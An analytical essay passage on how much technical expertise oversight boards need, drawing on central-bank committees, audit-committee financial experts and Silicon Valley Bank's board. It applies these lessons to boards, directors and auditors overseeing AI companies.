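Even a board of economists could not have challenged a decision that the bank never brought to it. Technical knowledge would probably have helped most in November 2020, because a member who understood financial markets would have known what analysis was missing. The board also had time to ask for it, unlike in March 2020, when the bank had to act fast.

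The board's lack of expertise seems to have affected the staff too. Some people inside and outside the bank told the panel that it lowered the demand for research. Many employees also saw an incentive to agree with their managers. If a lay board asks few technical questions, its advisers may get less practice at answering them. The board could then end up relying on weaker advice without knowing it.

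The old board still achieved good results. Over thirty years, inflation averaged about the middle of the bank's 2–3% target, and the economy performed at least as well as comparable ones. The panel did not try to judge whether interest rates had been right in the episodes it studied, so it based its case against the board on how the board worked.

### The case for business members

Some of the people the panel consulted wanted to keep a board of generalists. They argued that business leaders ask questions economists would not think of, are used to making decisions under uncertainty, and know what is happening in the economy before it appears in the statistics. The bank's executives had also said they valued business people's judgement. They may have been right, although they also had a reason to like a board that always accepted their recommendations.

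The argument about early information is the weakest, because a business leader can tell a board about falling orders without having a vote. The RBA already had a programme for interviewing firms, and the RBA Review expected it to keep supplying this kind of news. The argument about judgement is harder to dismiss, because setting interest rates involves a trade-off between inflation and jobs, and economists have no special authority on how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down.

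As a compromise, the panel wanted more members with deep knowledge of economics and finance, but not a board made up only of economists. Members from business would need enough knowledge or training to make an informed contribution. The panel's sample list of useful skills included economics, absorbing a lot of research quickly, running an organisation, and carrying out complex plans under uncertainty.

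### The new board and its votes

The panel kept the nine seats and the governor as chair in its design for the Monetary Policy Board, but it expected much more of the six external members. They would work about a day a week, attend staff briefings before the decision, question staff directly and have a small secretariat that reported to them. The board would meet eight times a year, leaving more time to prepare for each decision. Its papers would include alternatives to the executives' recommendation and staff arguments against that recommendation. External members would serve staggered five-year terms, so that no government could replace the whole board in a single term.

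The RBA published its *Progress Report on the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia* in December 2025. By then the bank and the government had addressed 41 of the panel's 51 recommendations, according to the RBA's summary.

The new board publishes how many members voted each way, but not their names. In July 2025 it surprised most economists by voting 6–3 to hold the interest rate, according to a commentary on Action Forex. *Another hawkish hold from the RBA* (2026), published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, lists three increases and two holds between February and August 2026. Two of those five votes were split.

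| Meeting | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold at 3.85% | 6–3 |
| February 2026 | Raise to 3.85% | Unanimous |
| March 2026 | Raise to 4.10% | 5–4 |
| May 2026 | Raise to 4.35% | 8–1 |
| June 2026 | Hold at 4.35% | Unanimous |
| August 2026 | Hold at 4.35% | Unanimous |

Four members dissented in the March vote, which investingLive's *Reserve Bank of Australia raise its cash rate by 25bps* (2026) reported. That vote would have been hard to imagine on the old board. Only three members sat on the board by virtue of their office, so at least one of the dissenters must have been an external member. In May only one member dissented, and Business News Australia's *RBA holds cash rate at 4.35pc* (2026) describes the unanimous vote in June as a shift in the board's cohesion.

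The reform may not be the only reason for the open disagreement. The old board might have split too if it had counted votes, and March 2026 was a difficult month because a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up fuel prices. A central bank can either wait for such a shock to pass or raise rates to stop it spreading. The RBA's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026) record that members noted waiting was harder when inflation had already been above target for some time.

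Outsiders also cannot tell whether the governor won these votes. The 6–3 split in July 2025 matches the board's division into six external members and three others. According to the commentary on Action Forex, the board was unlikely to have split that way, but the published count does not rule it out. The panel recommended withholding names because it feared that naming members would discourage frank discussion and expose them to lobbying, though it knew of no evidence that such lobbying had happened elsewhere. Without the names, researchers cannot study whether the board's economists and business leaders vote differently.

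### Insiders and outsiders at the Bank of England

The Bank of England publishes its Monetary Policy Committee's votes by name. The committee has five internal members, who hold executive jobs at the bank, and four external members, who are mostly part-time. The external members receive the same staff briefings as the internal ones and, according to the RBA Review, work the equivalent of three days a week. The committee is therefore useful for comparing insiders and outsiders who are all well informed.

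Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, analysed 971 votes by 19 members at 122 meetings between 1997 and 2007. Besley was an external member of the committee at the time. The researchers estimated a rule for each member, in which the interest rate she votes for depends on four things:

vote = *a* + *b* × (forecast inflation − target) + *c* × (forecast output gap) + *d* × (her previous vote)

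Here *a* reflects how high she generally likes rates to be, and *d* measures how gradually she changes her mind. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. The forecasts are the bank's own, two years ahead for inflation and one year ahead for output.

On average, *b* was about 0.32 and *d* about 0.90. If the inflation forecast rose one percentage point above target, a typical member would at first vote for a rate about a third of a point higher. If the forecast stayed there, she would eventually want a rate about three points higher, because each vote builds on the last.

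Members differed in the interest rates they preferred and in how gradually they adjusted them, but insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly in how they responded to the forecasts. A background in academia or the Treasury also made little difference, though two of the statistical tests for those groups found an effect. The study covered only 19 members, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between insiders and outsiders.

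The similarity may mean that insiders and outsiders judged the evidence independently and reached the same conclusions, or that they all started from the same forecast, which the bank's staff helped to produce. Besley and colleagues assumed that members shared the forecasts, so their method could not detect a member who distrusted the forecasts. They concluded that their results reinforce the role forecasting can play in shaping decisions. Kohn (2008), then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, commented on the study in *Expertise and Macroeconomic Policy* and called interest-rate decisions "judgment calls, informed by forecasts and discussions". A committee that relies heavily on one forecast can come close to single-source dependence, even if its members are experts.

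By contrast, *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* reports that outsiders and insiders respond differently to forecasts of inflation and output. It also reports that insiders prefer higher rates, vote as a bloc more often and are more often on the winning side, and argues that the system favours their choices. Five insiders who vote together can win every vote on a committee of nine, however good the outsiders' arguments are.

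### How votes change with experience

Members' votes can also change as they gain experience. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, found that members of the same committee became less likely to vote for high rates after an initial period. They attribute this to newcomers voting for high rates to convince the public, which does not yet know their views, that they are tough on inflation. If firms and workers expect low inflation, they set prices and wages accordingly, which makes inflation easier to control.

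In the model, each member combines shared information with a private assessment and votes for the higher rate when the evidence of inflationary pressure passes her threshold. For illustration, a newcomer might vote for the higher rate when she thinks such pressure is 40% likely, but a few years later only when she thinks it is 50% likely. The model predicts that everyone's threshold rises with experience, and most for members who care more about output and jobs. The votes fit both predictions. Outsiders tend to care more about output and jobs, so they change more than insiders do.

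In *First impressions matter*, an earlier version of the study, Hansen and McMahon (2011) tested and rejected the alternative explanations that members learn how the economy works or become more confident in their own judgement. They also found that the pattern did not fit members trying to please colleagues or advance their careers, and saw no sign that industry had captured the members.

The researchers then simulated the committee with and without this early toughness. In 93% of cases, the interest rate after five years was at least a quarter of a point higher with it. If setting rates too high is as bad as setting them too low, the committee also made fewer mistakes with it, an average of 4.0 over five years instead of 6.3. These figures depend on the model, but they give a reason to publish votes by name, which the Australian panel decided against. They also show that a newcomer's vote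 may be partly a message to outsiders, so anyone who reads it purely as her assessment of the evidence will overestimate how worried she is.

Hansen and McMahon suggest that new financial regulators could use the same tactic, acting tough early to discourage banks from taking risks. An AI regulator might do so too. The directors of an AI company have less reason to, because they can order staff to follow safety rules without first building a reputation.

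### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Publication can affect what members say as well as how they vote. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members, made up of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, and twelve vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members could expect it to publish future ones too.

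The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested for two effects of publication. Members who know that outsiders will read their words may avoid standing out, as Greenspan feared ("conformity"), but they may also prepare better ("discipline").

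The researchers could look for both discipline and conformity because the meetings had two parts. Members first gave their views on the economy, often from prepared remarks, and then discussed interest rates, which required them to respond to Greenspan's proposal. The researchers expected discipline to matter most in the first discussion and conformity in the second.

They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used software to sort the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, each a weighted list of words that tend to occur together, and estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each topic. They picked the topics that best predicted open disagreement with Greenspan. They could then calculate how many of these topics a member covered, how closely she matched her colleagues, and how likely she was to disagree.

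After October 1993, the discussion of interest rates became more like a series of speeches. Members spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Some of this change might have had other causes. Staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed short remarks, and the economy was changing too.

The researchers therefore compared members at the same meetings. A newcomer has more reputation to gain or lose than someone whose abilities everyone knows, so publication should affect her more. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with twenty more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before publication.

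| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements | No significant difference | −34% |
| Questions | No significant difference | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No significant difference | +9% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −7% | +6% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +4% |

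Newcomers seem to have arrived better prepared and with more topics of their own, but then taken less part in the debate. The fall in questions matters most for a body that depends on its technical members.

The evidence for better preparation is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990, when there was no change. The difference in numbers cited during the economic discussion was about as large as in the original comparison, although it was not statistically significant. Newcomers' greater use of data-related topics did not appear in this check, so it is better evidence of preparation.

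To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers measured influence with a method like the one Google developed to rank web pages. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talked about the same topics. After publication, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that discipline outweighed conformity.

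I would be too quick to say the decisions improved, however.

The score tracks shared topics, so it doesn't show whether Greenspan changed his mind. If a newcomer copied his topics at one meeting and he kept talking about them at the next, the newcomer could appear to have influenced him. These newcomers were also mostly experienced economists or bankers. A lay member might gain less from preparing and be more afraid of asking a naive question, and so respond differently to publication.

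### How a chair leads a committee of experts

Greenspan had one vote of twelve, but Hansen and colleagues describe the committee as working "rather like an advisory committee with Greenspan as a single decision maker". Other members offered opinions and sometimes disagreed, but they rarely if ever got a policy he opposed. He had real authority over people who understood the subject, without the formal right to decide alone.

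Greenspan's influence came partly from speaking order. Staff presented several options without recommending one, but Greenspan then spoke first and said which he preferred. Some members replied with little more than a sentence of support. Simultaneous voting would have made little difference, because everyone knew his choice before the vote.

Former governor Laurence Meyer recalled that Greenspan also met the other governors one at a time in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Meyer wrote that unless a member could win Greenspan over, "your view was not going to prevail". Meyer often used his remarks to try to influence the next meeting's decision, since he usually couldn't change the current one.

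The voting record fits his account. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but cast only 4 of the 76 dissents after 1993, with regional presidents casting the other 72. Governors worked in the same building as the chairman, while the presidents had their own banks and staff in other cities. Calomiris argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, so a unanimous vote may conceal an earlier disagreement. Publishing the transcripts may have encouraged this, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

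Staff forecasts and the agenda give a chair further advantages. A member who disputes the official forecast has to explain why the bank's economists are wrong, usually with far fewer people to help her. Between 2016 and 2019, the papers for Australia's old board described the economy at length but generally did not present alternative decisions. Two outside experts who advised the RBA Review wanted an external member to chair the new board, because chairs set the agenda and frame the discussion. The review panel kept the governor as chair, who knows the subject best and has to explain the decisions in public. Its other proposals, such as giving members their own staff support, reduce the governor's advantage without removing it.

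### Whether a group beats an individual

One reason to keep a committee of experts, even if one person can dominate it, is that groups may decide better than individuals without being slower. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested this in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). They had students run a simulated economy, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five. The students had to notice when a hidden shock had hit the economy and change the interest rate to keep inflation and unemployment close to their targets. Groups scored better than individuals and did not need more data before acting. It made little difference whether the groups decided by majority or unanimously.

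In a later experiment, Blinder and Morgan gave some groups a designated leader, and those groups did no better than the groups without one. But the student leaders had no forecasting staff and no influence over anyone's career, so the result is weak evidence about a chairman like Greenspan. It does suggest that a committee can reach a good decision without a leader.

The members of each group also saw the same data and had similar training. The experiment therefore shows the value of pooling judgement when every member can understand the evidence. It does not test a group in which only one member understands the evidence and the others have to rely on her judgement.

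### How far this carries over to AI

Central banks make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Besley and colleagues could estimate how individual members behaved because the committee had met 122 times in ten years. An AI company's board that ruled on three major releases a year would need about 40 years to match that. Frequent meetings also let a central bank correct mistakes sooner. If it raises rates by a quarter of a point too much, it can start reversing this at its next meeting, although some of the damage will already have happened. But an AI company cannot recall a dangerous model once it has published it for anyone to download.

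Lay members of a central bank's board also have more ways to check what the governor tells them. Governments publish figures on inflation and unemployment, and economists outside the bank publish their own forecasts. A business leader on the Australian board could read a newspaper to see whether the governor's recommendation was unusual. By contrast, the most important evidence about an unreleased AI model usually comes from the company that built it, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

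A central bank's results are also easier to judge than an AI board's. Anyone can compare inflation with a 2–3% target, and a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong develops a poor track record. These judgments are still uncertain, because nobody sees what would have happened at a different interest rate. An AI board has far fewer results to go by, and if it blocks a release, it may never learn whether the model was dangerous.

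The old Australian board had all these advantages and still rarely challenged its executives. A lay board at an AI company would probably find it harder to challenge its own, unless it has better access to staff and more time. The Australian failures that are easiest to prevent involved who made decisions, not forecasting. The bank extended one policy and abandoned it a year later without consulting the board. If there had been a written list of decisions that executives may not take alone, both sides would have known that this was a breach.

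## Corporate boards: the financial expert and the proposed AI expert

Australia replaced a whole board to get more expertise into its central bank. The US Congress took a much milder approach with companies in 2002, after a run of accounting scandals. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to disclose whether their audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and outside auditors, includes at least one financial expert. A company may go without one but must explain why.

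Some commentators now want to require AI expertise on boards. The financial expert rule is probably the closest precedent, and researchers have had two decades to study financial experts.

### Who counts as a financial expert

Congress left the definition to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *Disclosure Required by Sections 406 and 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (SEC, 2003) sets out five attributes. The expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, internal controls, and the work of an audit committee. She must be able to assess how companies apply accounting principles to estimates and reserves, where managers have the most discretion. She needs experience with financial statements about as complex as the company's own.

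One person must have all five attributes. Some commenters on the draft thought that several members could supply the attributes collectively, but the SEC pointed out that Congress had written "at least one member".

Commenters argued most about how strict the definition should be. The SEC first proposed that an expert must have personally prepared or audited financial statements. Companies, especially small ones, replied that they would struggle to find anyone who qualified. In industries with unusual accounting, such as insurance and oil, the few qualified people might all have ties to a competitor. The SEC accepted both objections. Its final definition also covers people who have analysed comparable statements, such as investment bankers, and people who have actively supervised others doing such work. It does not require experience in the company's own industry.

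The board decides who qualifies as a financial expert, and boards have found the definition easy to meet. CFO, a trade publication for finance executives, reported on a sample of 178 companies in 2005. All of them said they had a financial expert, but only 23% of the people they named had biographies that showed a background in accounting. The others may have qualified in another way. Still, if every company can meet the definition, investors learn little from the label about who could find a mistake in the accounts.

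### What the label does to a director's duties

Many companies feared that a director named as the expert would become the first target of any lawsuit, and that good candidates would refuse the role. The SEC therefore added a safe harbour, a provision that shields people from a legal risk. Under it, the label does not make the director an "expert" for other legal purposes, such as the stricter rules for experts who vouch for part of a document offering shares to investors. The label gives her no duties or liability beyond those of other committee members. It also leaves their duties unchanged, so a lay member must still look critically at the accounts.

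Even with the safe harbour, a lay member who has the same legal duty as before may find it easier to trust a colleague whom the company has publicly named as its expert. And because the label adds no liability, it gives the expert no new legal reason to check more carefully than the others do. The SEC could have created one by making her more liable, but it thought this would harm the committees' work. That leaves her reputation as the added reason to be careful, since the annual report names her.

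### Whether the experts improved audit committees

In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, Defond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied how share prices moved when companies appointed 702 new outside directors to audit committees before the Act took effect. They measured each share's abnormal return, roughly how far it moved beyond what the wider market would predict, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert. Prices did not react when the new member had other financial experience, although the SEC's final definition accepts it.

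The rise was concentrated among companies that already had fairly strong governance. Defond and colleagues suggest that strong governance may help a company use an expert's knowledge. That is plausible, since an accountant can do little if the committee ignores her. But a well-run company that hires an accountant may be giving investors other reasons for optimism at the same time.

*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* covers 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001 and also finds that share prices rose when the new members had financial expertise. Most of the companies were small, and all had chosen to announce the appointment, so they may have been the ones with the best news.

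A share price reflects what investors expect from an expert, which is weaker evidence than better accounts would be. Researchers who examined the accounts have linked fewer signs of manipulated earnings to committees that combine financial expertise with high standing relative to management, measured partly by how many other public companies' boards a member sat on. This is also a correlation, but it fits the share-price results, since an accountant who spots a dubious estimate still has to challenge a chief executive who may be better connected than she is.

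### Financial experts on bank boards before 2008

Shareholders generally want accurate accounts, so an audit committee's expert has a fairly clear task. Bank directors also help decide how much risk the bank should take, and here the evidence on expertise is less favorable. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk in the run-up to the 2007–2008 crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. Their earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), reported that the link between expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

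Minton and colleagues tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted, and concluded that this does not explain their results. They think the experts supported the risks, which were consistent with maximising shareholder value at the time.

An expert could reach that view without making a mistake. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $10 billion at stake, and a strategy has a 90% chance of earning $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $30 billion. Shareholders cannot lose more than their $10 billion, so on average they gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10, or $0.8 billion. Creditors and taxpayers would bear the other $20 billion of a loss, so the strategy loses $1.2 billion on average for all three groups combined. A director who understood this and cared only about shareholders would vote for the strategy, while a colleague who understood less might be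 too nervous to.

The study cannot prove that the experts caused the extra risk, because banks that already planned to trade complicated products may have recruited directors who understood them. Either way, the finding is a reason not to assume that expertise makes a board cautious. Canen and Iaryczower's estimates for FDA panels also support this, because how members weighed the two kinds of error hurt the weakest panels more than poor information did. A technical member can help an AI company's board see exactly how risky a release is, but the board may still release the model because the company would keep the profits and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

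### A bank board without the right experience

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had too little relevant experience on its board. The bank served mainly technology and life sciences companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money from investors. SVB put most of these deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, when California's bank regulator closed the bank. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review attributes the failure directly to the board and senior managers but also blames the Federal Reserve's own supervisors.

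Another part of the review, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, concludes that the board's experience was inadequate for a bank with more than $200 billion in assets. Some of SVB's directors knew finance. But according to *SVB and Lehman Brothers parallel lives*, an analysis by the consultancy Sodali, none of the twelve directors seems to have worked in commercial banking, which was most of SVB's business. Those with banking experience came from investment banks. An investment banker could satisfy the SEC's definition of a financial expert and still know little more than a lay member about how quickly depositors might withdraw their money.

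In May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and the California regulator wrote to the directors that the board lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large bank. The letter, made public after the bank failed, also describes how little the directors heard from anyone except management. The board's risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer. Both the risk committee and the audit committee relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, although those two officers were supposed to be an independent check on him and were the people best placed to contradict him.

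SVB had broken its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would last, rather than by reducing the risk. Later that year, the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and managers switched to less conservative assumptions there too. A director with technical expertise might have asked why the figures had improved when the bank's holdings hadn't. An AI company could likewise improve a safety test result by changing the pass mark or how it counts failures.

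But such a director would also have needed to see the figures. The Federal Reserve found that management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022, four months before the collapse. SVB's directors were short of both technical knowledge and inside information, and a new member with a banking background would have supplied only the technical knowledge until the board received better reports.

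SVB had also paid consultants, who in 2020 compared its practices with the standards for large banks and helped carry out a plan to close the gaps. The plan did not work, and neither the directors nor the chief risk officer noticed until supervisors began finding problems in late 2021. The chief risk officer, who lacked the experience for a bank of that size, left in April 2022, and the bank did not find a successor until December. A board that cannot judge its advisers can therefore keep paying for bad advice without realising it.

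It is less clear that experienced directors would have saved the bank. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, and the Federal Reserve says the board put short-run profits above managing risk. Given Minton and colleagues' evidence, directors who knew more about finance might have backed the same bet.

The supervisors knew a good deal more than the directors and still acted slowly. By March 2023 SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federal Reserve, 2023) that would have made the board assess its own qualifications, but SVB failed before they delivered it. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision announced the first results of an independent review (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision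 Bowman on initial findings*). The review found deep cultural failures in bank oversight, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). That is harsher than the Federal Reserve's own verdict that supervisors "did not fully appreciate" the danger. However, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so the harsher verdict does not yet seem to rest on new evidence.

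### The argument over AI directors

In *Board Oversight of AI* (April 2026), Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warn that if a board designates an AI expert, the other directors may defer to her too much and stop challenging her or management. Over time, they add, the other directors would also have less reason to learn about AI themselves. Few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the skills of a public-company director, they say, and many of those who do have investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers. They also think AI is central enough to call for an expert director at only a very small share of companies. They do not oppose such appointments outright, and say these difficulties should not put a company off a good candidate.

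The worry about learning resembles Aghion and Tirole's point that people who share the benefit of checking tend to leave it to each other. How much it matters depends on how much the lay members would otherwise learn. In the simple voting model, seven lay members could match an expert who is right 90% of the time only if each of them studied enough to be right about 72% of the time, up from 60%, and they all still judged independently. Directors who meet a few times a year probably won't manage that on the technical details of AI. They might manage it on a question such as whether to replace staff with software, where many of them start with relevant experience.

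A larger problem with the worry about deference is that a board without an AI expert still defers, usually to the company's own executives. Gesser and colleagues recommend relying on management and outside experts, and note that Delaware law fully protects directors who do so in good faith, provided that the company chose the experts with reasonable care. But this protection only affects whether shareholders can sue the directors. SVB's directors might have convinced a court that they relied on their consultants in good faith, but the bank would still have failed.

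The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, agrees with the law firm for a different reason. It notes that commentators have at various times also demanded directors who specialise in cybersecurity, environmental issues, staff management and geopolitics. It argues that a board that filled its seats this way would have fewer members who know how the business works. This argument is strong for a retailer or a hospital chain, but much weaker for an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because an AI expert on its board would also know the business.

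The main reason to appoint an AI expert as a director is that somebody on the board has to be able to judge whether the executives and consultants are competent. Lay directors can ask management for a report on an AI system, but they may not notice that it omits the test that matters. An expert on the board also sees every board paper and can raise a problem nobody asked about, whereas a consultant normally answers the questions in the contract. A director also has a vote, so her colleagues find it harder to drop her after an unwelcome opinion. The other directors don't have to defer to her. They can ask her what she would look for in a report and then question management themselves.

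If lawmakers wanted a disclosure rule for AI expertise, they could start from the SEC's five attributes. The right-hand column below is only an illustration of how those attributes might be adapted to AI.

| Financial expert, under the SEC's rule | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Understands accounting principles and financial statements | Understands how developers train and test models |
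| Can assess how companies apply the principles to estimates and reserves | Can judge whether a test result supports the conclusion that staff draw from it |
| Has prepared, audited or analysed comparably complex statements, or supervised such work | Has run, audited or analysed comparably complex tests, or supervised such work |
| Understands internal controls over financial reporting | Understands release approvals, monitoring and security |
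| Understands what an audit committee does | Understands what the board must decide about AI |

The SEC's experience suggests where such a rule would go wrong. Companies would press for a definition broad enough to include executives who had once overseen a technology project, and every board would soon report an expert. Under a strict definition, boards would struggle to find candidates without ties to a competitor, as insurers and oil companies did. The SEC avoided that problem by requiring general ability instead of experience in the same industry. An AI rule could similarly accept someone who had tested other kinds of complex systems, but that expert would know less about the model she had to judge. The first row of the translation is also the weakest, because accountants share written principles, while AI developers have far fewer settled standards for judging a test.

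### Whether three experts are better than one

MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) has studied how many technically informed directors a company needs. Its researchers call a director "digitally savvy" if she understands, from experience and education, how new technologies will affect business over the next decade. MIT Sloan Management Review's *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* explains that they searched the biographies of 40,000 directors, along with surveys, interviews and company communications, for words that suggest such experience.

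In 2019 the researchers found that companies with three or more such directors outperformed the rest. Becker's Hospital Review's *Companies with CIOs, tech experts on board see higher revenue growth* reports that, among 1,122 large US companies, these had 38% higher revenue growth, 34% higher return on assets and 17% higher profit margins. Companies with one or two did no better than companies with none. One board chair told the researchers that a single savvy director had changed little, that "when we had two, they talked mostly to each other", and that with three, digital matters came up in every conversation.

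The later results are less clear-cut. In *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 2024 data, first with the original 275 keywords and phrases and then with a list they had updated for newer technologies, including AI.

| | 2019, original keywords | 2024, original keywords | 2024, updated keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards with at least three savvy directors | 24% | 72% | 26% |
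| Link with financial performance | About 30% better on several measures | No significant link | Return on equity 10.9 points above the industry average, against 3.8 points below it for other companies |

Weill and colleagues conclude that ordinary digital knowledge had become a basic requirement by 2024 and that knowledge of AI now sets the better companies apart. They may be right, but the same numbers would appear if successful companies recruited directors from whatever field was in fashion, since these companies can afford sought-after people and are attractive to join. The researchers note that the companies with AI-savvy boards were probably larger and more highly valued. Comparing each company with its industry removes some of these differences but leaves many. Directors also use their biographies to promote themselves, and one who has attended a single presentation on AI can list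 it there.

The MIT research therefore shows only a correlation, which disappeared and then returned when the researchers changed the keywords. A better study would follow companies before and after they gained a third expert, ideally when something other than the company's own success had prompted the appointment. The researchers also measured growth and profit, while an AI company's board might care more about whether three experts stop more dangerous releases than one does. The MIT research has no data on that. The banks that Minton and colleagues studied suggest that the same experts could help profits and also make a disaster worse.

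A separate argument for having three experts doesn't depend on share prices. When two experts disagree, the lay members have to judge the question themselves, whereas a third expert can break the tie. If all three are right 90% of the time and judge independently, a majority of them is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% when two experts leave their disagreements to five lay members. Three is not a threshold, though, and the gain shrinks quickly if the experts are not independent of each other. A board with room for only two experts might do better to choose them from different backgrounds than to make room for a third who resembles the first two.

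Three experts can also keep a subject on the agenda, which may be what the board chair had noticed. Many companies use a technology committee for this. Weill and colleagues report that 15% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had one in 2024, up from 8% in 2019. One director estimated that the full board spent perhaps 20% of its time on technology strategy before the company set up such a committee, and 40% now. But these committees often look for growth, and a committee that spends its time on new products may have little left for safety.

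### Advisers, training, AI tools and auditors

A company that doesn't want a director with AI expertise can try to get the same help in other ways. The most familiar is to hire outside advisers, who suit a board that needs deep knowledge of one question for a few weeks. The main danger, as SVB's use of consultants shows, is that a lay board may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Advisers whom management chooses and pays also have a reason to please management. The board can reduce both problems by hiring the advisers itself and asking a second firm to review the most important conclusions.

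Training the lay members is an alternative to adding an expert. Gesser and colleagues think every director should have a basic knowledge of AI, and the directors whom Weill and colleagues interviewed recommended outside speakers, demonstrations and links with universities. Small individual gains can produce a larger gain for the board. If training raised seven lay members from 60% to 65% accuracy, a majority vote would be right 80% of the time instead of 71%, provided their mistakes stayed independent. They might not if management gave all of them the same course. The interviewed directors also advised boards to concentrate on "why, not how", because "how" takes too long. This makes sense for strategy but is poor advice for a safety decision, where the flaw often lies in how somebody ran the test.

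Directors have also started to use AI. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes boards that use it to summarise papers and rehearse difficult meetings, often without a formal policy. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director has the AI argue against every deal. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that its executives and directors use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI called SKAI a vote on its board in 2025. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

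These tools may help a lay member most by letting her ask basic questions in private. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that a director she has known for years is now asking questions they would never have asked before. Privacy helps somewhat with the reluctance that newcomers at the Federal Reserve seem to have felt once their words went on the record. With a capable model, a lay member can also spot when a safety report lacks a comparison group or an error rate, which is much of what a board wants from a technical member.

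Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, worries that boards will rely on an AI tool that few directors understand and fall into a new kind of groupthink. The risk is greatest when all the directors use the same model, because those who ask it the same question may arrive with the same opinion, each thinking the others reached it independently. If directors give the model only management's papers, its answers will also share management's blind spots. A board that rules on AI releases has another problem, because its assistant may be the company's own product or an earlier version of the model under review. The board could also consult a competitor's model, if it can do so without leaking secrets.

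Birchall's evidence comes largely from people who sell these tools or services to boards. But one of them, Pippa Begg of Board Intelligence, called giving an AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap". In her company's survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep.

External auditors come closest to the arrangement Congress created for company accounts. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards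 to audit against.

An auditor could give a lay board a technical opinion that does not come from management, which SVB's directors lacked. The board gains little if executives choose the firm, set its questions and summarise its report, but much more if the auditor can examine raw test results and meet the directors without executives in the room. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) tell boards to take a more active part in overseeing AI. They write for the accounting firm EY, which could profit from such audits, but the advice is sound because somebody on the board has to understand the auditor's report. In financial reporting, Congress wanted companies to have both an auditor and a director who could question the auditor's work, whereas the accord's published deadlines cover only the auditor.

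## Experiments on lay judges who hear one expert or two

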